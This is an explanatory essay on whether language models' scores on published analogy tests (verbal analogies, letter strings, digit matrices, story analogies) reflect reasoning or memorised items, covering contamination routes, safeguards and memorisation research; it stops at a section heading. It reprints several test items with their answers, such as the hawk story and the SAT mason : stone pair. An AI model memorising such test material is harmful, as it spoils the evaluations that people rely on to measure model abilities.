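# Analogical reasoning or memorised test items? How published psychology tasks complicate claims about language models

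## The analogy tests and the claim built on them

Analogical reasoning means finding that two situations share a pattern of relations and using that match to draw a conclusion about one of them. Psychologists study it by giving people short puzzles, such as finishing a pair of words, continuing a pattern of letters, or saying which of two stories has the same plot as a third. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same kinds of puzzles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models often scored well. Researchers disagree about what those scores mean, partly because the models learn from text gathered from the web, where many of the puzzles also appear. Much of the argument has centred on *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA),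 compared people with OpenAI's model GPT-3.

### Relations, and relations between relations

The best-known account of analogy is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Her main example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Someone who knows about the solar system (the source of the analogy) and wants to understand the atom (the target) pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. They can then infer that an electron should revolve around the nucleus, because a planet revolves around the sun.

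Gentner asked which pieces of knowledge people carry across in an analogy, and she sorted them by their form. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as YELLOW(sun). A relation links two or more objects, such as ATTRACTS(sun, planet). People mostly drop the attributes and keep the relations, so when they compare an atom to the solar system, they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because the analogy depends only on the doubling.

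Some relations link other relations. Causes are the usual case:

CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]

If the nucleus replaces the sun and the electron replaces the planet, the whole causal statement applies to the atom. Gentner calls causal relations like this higher-order relations. They explain why people who know that the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet carry only the difference in mass over to the atom, though the two statements have the same form. Gentner's explanation, the systematicity principle, is that people favour relations that belong to a connected system. The difference in mass belongs to one, since the sun would circle the planet if the planet outweighed it, but the difference in heat does not.

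A sunflower resembles the sun in its attributes and in none of these relations. Gentner calls such a match mere appearance, and a good analogy test must not be solvable by mere appearance alone. Appearance can also make an analogy easier or harder to recognise without determining the answer. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a review for language-model researchers, distinguish near analogies, whose two situations come from similar domains, from far analogies, whose situations have little in common except the relations. People generally find near analogies easier.

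The review also separates mapping, the pairing-up described above, from retrieval, which is calling a useful source to mind. Theorists treat mapping as central, and Gentner (2025), in an encyclopedia entry, describes general agreement that it works by aligning like relations. Most of the tests below give the solver both situations, so they measure mapping but not retrieval.

### Five kinds of test

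Psychologists value analogy tests as good measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about novel situations. The tests measure it well because scores on verbal, mathematical and spatial analogies correlate strongly with one another, as Holyoak explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*.

A **four-term verbal analogy** has the form "A is to B as C is to what?" One item from the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test is love : hate :: rich : ?, with "poor" and "wealthy" as the choices. Love and hate are opposites, so the answer is "poor". Other items are based on synonyms, categories (vegetable : cabbage :: insect : beetle) or functions (drive : car :: burn : wood).

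The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced **letter-string analogies** in the early 1980s, according to Mitchell's *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". A literal-minded solver could read it as "replace the last letter with e" and answer i j k e, which also fits the example, though hardly anyone would prefer it. Test writers make the puzzle harder by making the target less like the source. With i i j j k k l l, the solver has to treat each pair of letters as a single letter and answer i i j j k k m m. No answer is correct by logic alone, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu used their own intuitions to decide which answers to count as right, as Lewis and Mitchell (2024) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning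 in Large Language Models*.

A **digit matrix** is a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell empty:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | ? |

Each row rises by two, so the missing digit is 9. Other grids repeat a digit down a column, or shuffle the same three digits from row to row. Harder ones put several digits in each cell, with a separate rule for each position. Others use logical rules. For example, the middle cell of a row may hold every digit that appears in either neighbour. Webb, Holyoak and Lu invented the format and modelled its rules on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a picture test from 1938 that psychologists regard as one of the best measures of fluid intelligence.

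In a **story analogy**, the solver reads a source story and decides which of two others is more analogous to it. In one source story, a hunter shoots at Karla, a hawk, with featherless arrows and misses. She sees that he wants feathers and gives him some, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. Both of the other stories are about Zerdia, a small country with the world's best computers, and its neighbour Gagrach. In the first, Gagrach attacks and misses, Zerdia offers to sell it computers, and Gagrach promises peace. In the second, Zerdia sells Gagrach a computer in exchange for a promise of peace, but Gagrach later uses the computer to guide missiles and conquers Zerdia. Both have an attack, a sale and a promise, but only the first connects them as Karla's story does, with the failed attack leading to the sale and the sale leading to a lasting promise. This is a far analogy;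 the near version replaces the countries with an eagle and a sportsman.

Solving a problem by analogy requires more than recognition. In Karl Duncker's radiation problem, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do this would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this unprompted, but more do after reading about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once.

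Researchers still use these formats to test language models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a 2026 review, lists letter strings, matrices and story analogies among the tasks.

### Why the problem has to be new

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In training, a computer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next more probable. GPT-3's training text was web-based and contained over 400 billion tokens. This training doesn't require anyone to write lessons on analogy. The same process that lets a model learn grammar or the meaning of "hate" can also make a specific continuation more probable after a specific question.

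Zero-shot, a key term in this debate, usually means that the model answers without worked examples in the prompt. Webb, Holyoak and Lu also use it to mean that the model has had no direct training on the task, and they call this kind of reasoning the capacity "most central to human thought". Testing it requires problems the solver has not seen before. If a person gets the answer key to an intelligence test a week in advance, their score will reflect how well they remember the key. In the supplement to the preprint of their study, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) accept that if GPT-3 had memorised test materials, this would undermine the use of those materials as a test of zero-shot reasoning.

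However, some test items are newer to a model than others. A model may never have seen a particular letter string but have seen hundreds like it. The same is true of a student who has worked through a book of practice puzzles, and people disagree about how much credit the student deserves for the score.

### What Webb, Holyoak and Lu did

They tested text-davinci-003, the newest version of GPT-3 at the time. OpenAI had trained the base model further on public computer code, fine-tuned it on example prompts with good responses, and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to produce responses that the second network rates highly.

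Webb and colleagues created two sets of problems for the study. The digit matrices were new in both content and format, while the letter strings were new problems in Hofstadter's existing format. The other problems came from earlier psychology research or tests. The verbal analogies came from four collections: the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test (Lu, Wu and Holyoak, 2019); a set from Sternberg and Nigro (1980); questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, collected by Turney and colleagues (2003); and a set from Jones and colleagues (2022). The stories came from Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993). For problem-solving, the team used the radiation problem, with the general's story from Gick and Holyoak (1980), and a children's task from Holyoak, Junn and Billman (1984) about moving gumballs to a bowl out of reach.

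| Task | Origin of the items | Amount given to GPT-3 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | New | 40 problems of each of 32 subtypes | 40 UCLA undergraduates |
| Letter strings | New items, known format | 1,200, plus 200 that go from letters to real-world concepts | 57 UCLA undergraduates |
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | Published 2019 | 80 problems | 57 online workers |
| Sternberg and Nigro | Published 1980 | 200 problems | 20 Yale undergraduates |
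| SAT questions | Collected 2003 | 374 problems | Estimated average of high-school test-takers |
| Jones and colleagues | Published 2022 | 120 problems | 241 Wayne State undergraduates |
| Story analogies | Published 1993 | 72 comparisons from 18 source stories | 54 UCLA undergraduates |
| Problem-solving | Published 1980 and 1984 | A handful of sessions | None; findings from the original studies |

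The human comparison groups differed between tasks, so the headline of UCLA's announcement, Ober's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, fits some rows of the table better than others. The team ran new experiments with UCLA students for the matrices, letter strings and stories, but used older data for the verbal analogies. The published article describes the 57 people who took the UCLA verbal test as Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with at least a high-school education. The preprint describes them as UCLA undergraduates in its methods section but as Mechanical Turk participants in its results section.

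The way GPT-3 answered also varied. On letter strings it had to write out the answer, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. On the matrices it both wrote an answer and chose from eight options. For multiple choice on the matrices and verbal analogies, the researchers appended each option to the problem in turn and counted the one the model gave the highest probability as its choice, rather than asking it to pick a letter. On the verbal tests they also left each finished problem in the prompt, with GPT-3's choice, before adding the next one, to imitate a person working down a list. Most of those items therefore came after a run of similar ones, though the prompt didn't show which of GPT-3's answers were right.

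From these results, the authors concluded that GPT-3 "appears to display an emergent ability to reason by analogy", meaning that the ability arose from training on text prediction, without anyone training the model for it. They based this claim on two findings. GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on most of the text-based tasks, with the stories as the main exception. It also tended to do worse on the kinds of problems that people find hard, such as matrices with several different rules.

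The claim covers what GPT-3 can do and leaves open how it does it. Webb and his colleagues considered that the model might have developed something like human mapping, but also that it might solve the problems in a fundamentally different way from people. They also noted that GPT-3 had no memory of past episodes to search for analogies and handled physical problems badly. In the UCLA announcement, Webb regretted that his team could only give the model inputs and read its outputs, a method "not as decisive as we'd like it to be".

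### Three ways to reach the right answer

Suppose a model completes love : hate :: rich : ? with "poor". It could have memorised the item, used a shortcut, or applied the relation between love and hate to "rich".

The simplest form of memory is item memorisation, in which the training data contained the exact question and its answer, and the model stored the pair. The presence of such text in the training data is called contamination, which makes memorisation possible but does not prove that it happened. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her write-up of a 2025 keynote lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrows Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for a looser form, in which a model can piece the answer together from similar questions and answers without having been trained on the exact question. The new matrices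 and letter strings rule out item memorisation for GPT-3. They are weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, especially the letter strings, whose format had circulated for decades. Both sets were released with the study, so a later model may well have been trained on them.

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right answer without the relation the test is meant to measure. In vegetable : cabbage :: insect : ?, it is easy to choose "beetle" over "frog" without seeing the first pair, because a beetle is an insect. Ignoring the first pair probably fails on drive : car :: burn : ?, because "fire" goes with "burn" at least as readily as the correct answer, "wood". Psychologists often include such wrong answers on purpose. In the picture analogies of *Children's Failure in Analogical Reasoning Tasks*, every set of four options included one that was related to the third term but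 did not complete the analogy.

Mitchell uses Clever Hans as a cautionary tale. Hans was a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's expressions, since Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Mitchell draws a recent parallel from her own group's work on ConceptARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles. When current reasoning models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the models' stated rule was wrong or unintended.

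The remaining possibility is that the model represents the relation (these two are opposites) and applies it to the new term, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. The model could do this even if it had learned about opposites only from text; people also have to learn what "hate" means before they can solve the item. If this explanation is right, the model should still perform well when a problem is changed in ways that preserve the relation. Lewis and Mitchell tested this prediction with materials that included letter strings in altered alphabets. A drop in performance on altered problems is some evidence against the relational explanation, but it can have other causes, since a changed problem may also be harder to read or work through.

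Other researchers study models' internal representations. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that when models succeed on story analogies, their representations of the two stories are more strongly aligned, even where the stories share few words. This is roughly what a mapping process should look like, but the correlation does not establish that the alignment produces the answer. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) calls it unclear whether models' apparent analogies reflect abstraction or "sophisticated pattern-matching".

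A model can also combine the three, which makes a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. On an 80-item test, it might recall ten answers, get thirty by word association and work out the rest. It can also combine them within one item. Webb and colleagues thought it likely that an earlier GPT-3 variant owed its good results on matrices and letter strings to its training on computer code, which is full of regular strings of characters. If so, practice on similar-looking material had taught the model to handle that kind of pattern, but it still had to find the particular rule in each new problem.

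## How test items reach the training data

Because the digit matrices and letter strings in the GPT-3 study were new, the worry about memorised items concerns the older verbal analogies and stories. OpenAI has never released GPT-3's training text, so nobody outside the company can search it for items such as the story of the hawk and the hunter. Researchers have had to argue about where the items had appeared and whether text collected to train a language model would have included those sources.

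### The inventory

The most obvious route is a public download. *Verbal analogy problem sets* (Ichien, Lu and Holyoak, 2020) described 32 collections of analogy problems and gave the address of a zip file on a UCLA server where anyone could download them, except for three marked as not publicly available. Lu and Holyoak, who later wrote the GPT-3 study with Webb, therefore knew better than most people where to find these materials.

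They made the inventory because researchers in education, AI and psychology all used analogy tests but had no easy way to find one another's. Testing companies had written questions for schoolchildren, AI researchers had generated thousands of short items to check how well their programs represented words, and psychologists had written smaller sets for experiments. The inventory was meant to help research on analogy "in both humans and machines", so its authors expected people to test computers with it.

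The sets vary widely in size. In the Google analogy test, 32 pairs such as amazing : amazingly produce 992 problems, because the makers matched every pair with each of the other 31. The entry for the radiation problem is one problem with a few stories. Fifteen of the sets come from cognitive psychology, and many of these include data on how accurately or quickly people answered. Researchers need such data to compare a model with people, so they have a good reason to keep using the same few sets. Webb and colleagues believed that their four verbal collections were the only four-term sets with human results available.

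Of those four, the SAT questions also have their own page outside the inventory, *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*, where the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) records how well various programs have done on them. The newest items come from *Differential effects of semantic distance, distractor salience, and relations in verbal analogy* by Jones, Kmiecik and colleagues (2022), who posted them as a spreadsheet in an online research repository.

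| Item set | Size | First published | Where the text is | Do answers come with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 problems | 2019 | Inventory archive; the GPT-3 study's public repository | Almost certainly, since the repository includes the code for the study |
| Sternberg and Nigro | 180, 197 or 200 problems, depending on the account | 1980 | Inventory archive | For sample items in later papers |
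| SAT questions | 374 problems | 2003 as a collection | On request; also listed in the inventory; originals on preparation sites and in guidebooks | For the sample question on the ACL page |
| Jones set | 120 problems built from 60 analogies | 2022 | Authors' spreadsheet; inventory archive, according to the GPT-3 study | Yes, the spreadsheet separates right from wrong options |
| Gentner's stories | 18 source stories, each with four others | 1993 | Inventory archive; the public repository of a 2024 follow-up study | Yes for the hawk story, which the GPT-3 preprint prints with labels |

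People keep track of these materials loosely. For example, Ichien and colleagues give the size of the Sternberg and Nigro set as 180 problems in their text and 197 in their table, and Webb and colleagues used 200. More than one version may be in circulation, so a search for the wording of one could miss another.

The order of an item's options can also reveal the answer without an answer key. Webb and colleagues print eight sample items from the verbal sets, each with two options, and list the correct option first in all eight.

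### The argument from the supplement

In a supplement to their preprint, Webb and colleagues explain why they think GPT-3 had probably not trained on the older verbal items and stories. Their argument has four steps:

1. The items are in the inventory's archive, which a reader has to download.
2. As far as the authors know, nobody has published them directly on a web page.
3. A web crawl, which is an automated collection of web pages, would therefore probably have missed them.
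4. GPT-3 learned from a web crawl, so it probably never saw them.

They make an exception for the SAT questions, where they rely on the collection not being public. They concede that someone at OpenAI could have added any of the verbal sets on purpose. They also tried to get GPT-3 to reproduce the items and found no sign that it could.

The most convincing part of the argument is that a crawl would miss the zip file. GPT-3's main source was Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free collection of billions of web pages. A crawler follows links and saves whatever each address returns. A zip file's contents are compressed and can't be read as text until someone unpacks them, which a developer extracting sentences from web pages has little reason to do. GPT-3 is therefore unlikely to have learned the hawk story from this archive through Common Crawl.

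PDFs are harder to rule out. Journals distribute articles as PDFs, and academics often put copies on their own websites. Common Crawl saves some of these files, though for years it cut each one off at a megabyte. Turning them into text takes extra work, and scans of old articles often come out damaged, with stray spaces inside words. Developers increasingly think the work is worthwhile. In 2025 the AI company Hugging Face released FinePDFs, a training set made entirely of text from PDFs. OpenAI has not said whether it extracted text from PDFs to train GPT-3.

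Besides a web crawl, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two collections of books and the English Wikipedia, and a textbook on reasoning could easily reprint a few classic problems. The tested version was also trained on public code from GitHub, where researchers often store their data beside their programs. The analogies may not have been included, since a filter that kept only program files would have dropped a spreadsheet of word pairs. Still, showing that the analogies were missing from the web crawl would not show that they were missing from the training data.

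The weakest step is the claim, qualified with "to our knowledge", that no web page carried the items. The SAT questions are the clearest problem. Webb and colleagues write that the collection is not public and that relatively few researchers have it. But according to Ichien and colleagues, Turney and his colleagues assembled it from unofficial SAT preparation websites, the Educational Testing Service's website, a book of real SAT questions and other guidebooks. A crawler could have found many of the questions, perhaps with answers, without access to the collection.

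It isn't clear that the collection is private. Ichien and colleagues include it in their inventory and don't mark it as one of the sets unavailable to the public. Webb and colleagues direct readers to the ACL page for it, but to the archive for the Sternberg and Nigro items. The two papers' accounts of this set are hard to reconcile, even though the papers share two authors.

The evidence of exposure is weaker for the other verbal sets. Authors usually print only an item or two. The inventory article, for example, illustrates the Sternberg and Nigro format with yes : no :: true : ? and gives the answer "false". A leak of this size would hardly change a score on 200 problems. Exposure would matter only if a large part of a set had appeared somewhere readable, and there is no direct evidence that this had happened before GPT-3's training.

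GPT-3's training data very likely included many problems like those in the psychologists' tests, even if it included none of the actual items. Some of the school materials in the inventory came from ordinary web pages. Ichien and colleagues took 209 practice questions from the tutoring company Varsity Tutors, and more from a site that offers analogy worksheets for every school grade. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included similar letter-string problems, and give the address of a page at Indiana University that discusses them. They don't raise this possibility for verbal analogies, where it seems at least as likely.

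Webb and colleagues are inconsistent about which sources could have exposed the model to the test items. For the radiation problem, they count the original 1980 article and later web discussions as possible exposure, and they ask readers to interpret the results with caution. For the stories, they consider the archive and web pages, but not the 1993 article in which the stories first appeared. Some difference in treatment is reasonable because the radiation problem is much more famous. Still, if a journal article from 1980 could have reached the training data, so could one from 1993.

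A few web searches for the hawk story found no page that reprints it other than the GPT-3 preprint. This only weakly supports the authors' impression, because search engines leave out much of the web and their current results can't show what was online when OpenAI collected its data.

### The opposite judgement

Lewis and Mitchell, who repeated the story experiment with GPT-4, reached the opposite view. They write that published tests such as the story analogies "are likely to have appeared" in the pre-training data of GPT models. They don't say which sources would have contained the stories, so this is a judgement about how companies build training sets, not a finding from the data. They also say it's unclear how exposure would affect a model's accuracy, and ask only for caution in interpreting the results.

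The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the two teams were mostly concerned with different models. Webb and colleagues defended their results for GPT-3, and said that very little was known about GPT-4 except that the model and its training set were both probably larger. A text absent from GPT-3's training data could well be in GPT-4's.

Webb and colleagues tried to make GPT-3 reproduce the items, which gives evidence about whether it had memorised them, while Lewis and Mitchell were discussing whether the text was in its training data at all. A model can train on a story and be unable to recite it afterwards, so GPT-3's failure to complete a story is only weak evidence that the story was absent from the data.

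GPT-3's training data probably included some individual SAT questions. It may also have included the stories, more likely from a copy of an article than from the archive. Of the older materials, the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test is the most likely to have been absent, because it dates only from 2019 and the UCLA group wrote it for research, not exam preparation. These estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI could replace them all by searching the text of the training data.

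### Why the publication date misleads

The available dates suggest but do not prove that the Jones items were absent from GPT-3's training data, which would make its score on them free of contamination. OpenAI gave June 2021 as the end of the training data for text-davinci-003, the version in the study, and the journal accepted the article by Jones and colleagues in January 2022.

However, Webb and colleagues list the Jones items as part of the inventory archive, and the inventory article went online on 2 January 2020. If the items were in the archive from the beginning, they were public almost a year and a half before GPT-3's training data ends, and two years before the article that introduced them appeared.

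The records are not quite consistent on this. The list printed in the inventory article has no Jones set, though it includes a set of 720 problems from a 2019 paper by Kmiecik, Brisson and Morrison, two of whom also worked on the 2022 article. The UCLA group may have added the Jones items later. The archive is on a university server, and its owners can replace the file without changing the article or its date. Or Webb and colleagues may have been wrong about what the archive contained in 2020. Either way, readers can't tell from either article's date when the items first went online.

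Parts of the items are older still, because Jones and colleagues built their 60 analogies from word pairs in experiments published between 2003 and 2019, including Kmiecik's. They gave each analogy two alternative wrong answers, one closely associated with the third term and one less so, which would account for the 120 problems in the GPT-3 study. A model's training data could therefore include two words paired for the same relation in an earlier paper's materials without including the finished problem. This exposure would give the model more than general familiarity with the format, but it would not amount to memorising the item.

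An old publication date can also mislead. Gentner's stories are from 1993, but a data collector could obtain them only after someone posted the text in a form it could read, and a citation doesn't give that date.

### How testing spreads the items

Whether or not GPT-3 was trained on these test items, there have since been many more ways for them to reach the training data of later models, and researchers who test models have created several. The preprint by Webb and colleagues prints the hawk story with all four of its companion stories and labels each companion as a correct or incorrect target. The supplement reprints the stories as the team presented them to GPT-3, along with GPT-3's choices and explanations. In one, GPT-3 explains that Zerdia offers its computers for a promise of peace just as Karla offers her feathers. Training a model on this document gives it the question, the right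 answer and an explanation of why it is right.

The same preprint gives the address of the archive and has a public GitHub repository containing the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test, along with the new matrices, letter strings and human results. Crawlers and dataset builders can collect files from a GitHub repository much more easily than from a zip file on a laboratory server. So the supplement's argument, whether or not it holds for GPT-3, would no longer work for this test.

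Testing a model can also send the items directly to the company that makes it. Webb and colleagues had no programming access to GPT-4, so they entered all 72 story comparisons into the ChatGPT website. OpenAI can train on conversations from its consumer service unless the user opts out. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained on these conversations, which contained the questions and GPT-4's replies but no answer key.

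Lewis and Mitchell published more test items while trying to deal with the problem. They paraphrased the correct answer to each of the 18 stories to remove a superficial resemblance to the source, and posted the originals and the paraphrases in their own repository. Their paper also prints a complete example, which sets the stories side by side, sentence by sentence, and identifies the right answer. In the source story, a mule named Julius suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. In the correct answer, a girl named Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to find out, but can't afford them. A team repeating this experiment on a model trained in 2026 would have to write new paraphrases.

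Researchers have good reason to publish their test materials, because others need them to check the results. Because Webb and colleagues shared detailed data, Lewis and Mitchell could see that GPT-4 did better when the correct story came first. But publication also means that a finding about contamination in one model may not hold for later ones. Even if GPT-3 had never seen the hawk story, a model whose developers collected their data after the preprint came out might have.

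### Safeguards

The oldest safeguard for these sets is to give them only to people who ask. Readers of the ACL page have to request the 374 SAT questions from Peter Turney, and the page prints only one (mason : stone, with carpenter : wood as the answer). This keeps the full set off the ACL page, but not off the preparation websites the questions came from. The safeguard also weakens as more people get the questions. The ACL page lists results for 18 programs, from at least six research groups besides Turney's, and a study that gave the questions to crowd workers. Each group needed a copy of the questions and could have posted it online.

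A second method is to encrypt the file with a password and publish the password next to the download link. A person can easily open the file, but an automated collector gets only unreadable data. The inventory's zip file may have had a little of this protection by accident, because a collector would have had to unpack it. The protection ends once someone uploads the unpacked contents elsewhere, as researchers routinely do when they share materials for a replication.

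Researchers can also put a marker string in each file, a long random code that appears nowhere else, and ask developers to leave any document containing it out of the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, does this. A marker can expose a leak, since a model that can produce the code must have trained on some text that contained it. But it keeps the items out only if developers filter for it, and it doesn't protect copies that lack the code, such as the hawk story quoted in an article.

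Ichien and colleagues ask users to cite the original papers and to respect copyright when reproducing items, but they don't mention encryption or markers. Their requests were ordinary ones to make of other scientists in January 2020, but they don't protect the items from automated collection. Adding a marker to these sets now would be too late, because unmarked copies are already in other people's papers and repositories. The remaining option for the items in the table is to test each new model for signs that it has memorised them.

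## What a model can keep from a published test, and how it would show

A model might be able to recite the hawk story without having learned which of the two Zerdia stories is the right answer, or it might have learned the answer without being able to recite the text. These two kinds of memory would lead to different mistakes on a changed version of the test, so it helps to work out what a model could have kept before looking for signs of memory.

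### How training stores a text

Suppose the training data contains the line "love : hate :: rich : poor". At the last word, the computer calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "poor". The loss is 1.6 if that probability was 0.2, and 0.1 if it was 0.9. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. It does this for every word in the line, so the model learns to predict the question as well as the answer.

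Training uses the same parameters to predict all the text rather than storing each line separately, so any later update can strengthen or weaken the effect of an earlier line. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses "memorised" to mean that a model's parameters encode a specific sequence so that it gets a very high probability.

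Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured how this happens in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They split the effect of an update on a given passage into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the model's loss on the passage changes when the parameters change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower that loss fastest. An update with positive alignment helps the model memorise the passage, and one with negative alignment makes the model forget it.

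In the one-billion-parameter model, passages that were never memorised had an alignment of about 0.18 with the updates they caused. The figure was about 0.25 for memorised passages with at most five copies in the data, and 0.3 to 0.4 for those with more copies. The rest of the training data worked against the frequent passages but had almost no effect on the rare ones. Frequent passages therefore seem to need their repetitions because training keeps overwriting them, while a rare passage can survive if other text does not overwrite it. These are averages over 32 passages of each kind, with simulated updates, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

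The pattern suggests that distinctive wording should help a model retain a text, though Eichin and colleagues did not test this. Thousands of other texts change what the model predicts after "rich", but hardly any mention Zerdia or Gagrach.

### What makes verbatim recall likely

To test for verbatim recall, researchers usually give a model a stretch of training text and check whether it continues the text exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) multiplied the probabilities of the next 50 tokens to get the probability of an exact continuation. This test is demanding, because even a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance has only about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50. They counted anything above 0.1% as recall. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices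 and popular quotations came close to that threshold.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could recall about 0.6% of the passages sampled from a large collection of books. It had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, but less than 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete a few passages from one such book because they were famous quotations that appear all over the web. A model could learn the radiation problem in the same way, even if its developers never collected the original article.

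Repetition is the best-established cause of verbatim recall. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested this by adding book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with one billion or eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. With 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise the material, and more training data weakened the effect. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. According to the review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), earlier extraction studies had linked recall to repetition, model size and the length of the text.

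A text can also affect a model well before the model can recite it. In one of the Hubble models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the model assigned to it, but exact recitation only became detectable at sixteen. GPT-3's training data probably contained few copies of the hawk story, if any, so recitation is unlikely, but the story could still have had a weaker effect. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, far more than any Hubble model, so it may have needed fewer copies.

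GPT-3 had plenty of room to store the analogy tests. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but if it also holds for GPT-3, that model could store about 80 gigabytes. That is not enough for all of its training text, but the analogy tests would take up a negligible part of that capacity.

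The training method also affects what a model keeps. *Apertus* (2025) left selected tokens out of the loss, so that its models never trained on a long unbroken passage. The models showed no verbatim recall of inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures.

### Five things a model could keep

Most obviously, a model might have stored a test item word for word, such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?", with or without the answer. Only the answer would help it. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They fine-tuned a Llama model on the questions alone, and it became very good at predicting the questions but no better at answering them.

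A model can also keep the answer without the question. In another run, Yax and colleagues showed the model each question but adjusted the parameters only to make the answer more probable. Accuracy became very high, but the model predicted the wording of the questions no better than if it had never seen them. Developers commonly fine-tune chat models this way. If a developer included the SAT question mason : stone, the model might answer "carpenter : wood" every time without being able to recite the question.

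A model could also have learned a paraphrase or translation, such as a textbook's retelling of the general's story or a French version of the hawk story. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions may remain after a developer deletes exact copies of a test. A retelling may help a model more than the original would, since it tends to keep the events that matter and drop the rest.

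The Hubble experiments give mixed evidence on how well models learn from paraphrases. After training on paraphrased biographies, the larger model could pick out a missing fact 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the person's name, training on paraphrases worked better than training on exact copies. But training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, didn't help the models answer the original questions. This may be due more to the models than to the paraphrases, because Hubble models trained on this amount of data scored barely above chance on MMLU anyway.

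The fourth thing a model could keep is the format and its usual solution. A model trained on hundreds of worksheets with A : B :: C : ? could learn that the relation is usually an opposite, a category or a function, and that a tempting wrong option is often associated with the third term. For letter strings, it could learn to try "next letter in the alphabet" first. It would then do well on new items.

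Finally, a model could have learned the published finding about how people respond. For letter strings, this is effectively an answer key, because the right answer is the one people prefer. On other tests, it would let a model imitate the pattern of what people find difficult, for example by doing better on near analogies than on far ones. This matters because Webb and colleagues used GPT-3's human-like pattern of difficulty as part of their evidence.

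The closest research on this is about questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four psychological inventories and found that models could recall the items, explain the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score. But a model trying to solve an analogy would have to get hard items wrong on purpose to look human, which seems unlikely unless the prompt asks it to answer like a participant.

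The table shows what to expect from a model that could rely on only one of these things. The last row covers the alternative, in which the model can find and apply the relation.

| What the model has | Original item | Paraphrase | New item of the same type | New type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item word for word, with its answer | Right; can recite it | Right only if enough of the wording survives | No help | No help |
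| The answer without the question | Right; can't recite the question | Uncertain | No help | No help |
| A paraphrase or translation | Often right | Often right | Little help from one, perhaps more from many | Little or no help |
| The format and its usual solution | Better than chance | About the same | About the same | Little help; harmful if the old solution misleads |
| The finding about people | Human-like answers and errors | The same, if it recognises the item | The same, if the finding covers the type | No help |
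| The ability to apply the relation | Right | Right | Right | Right, if it can follow the new instructions |

### The hawk story under each explanation

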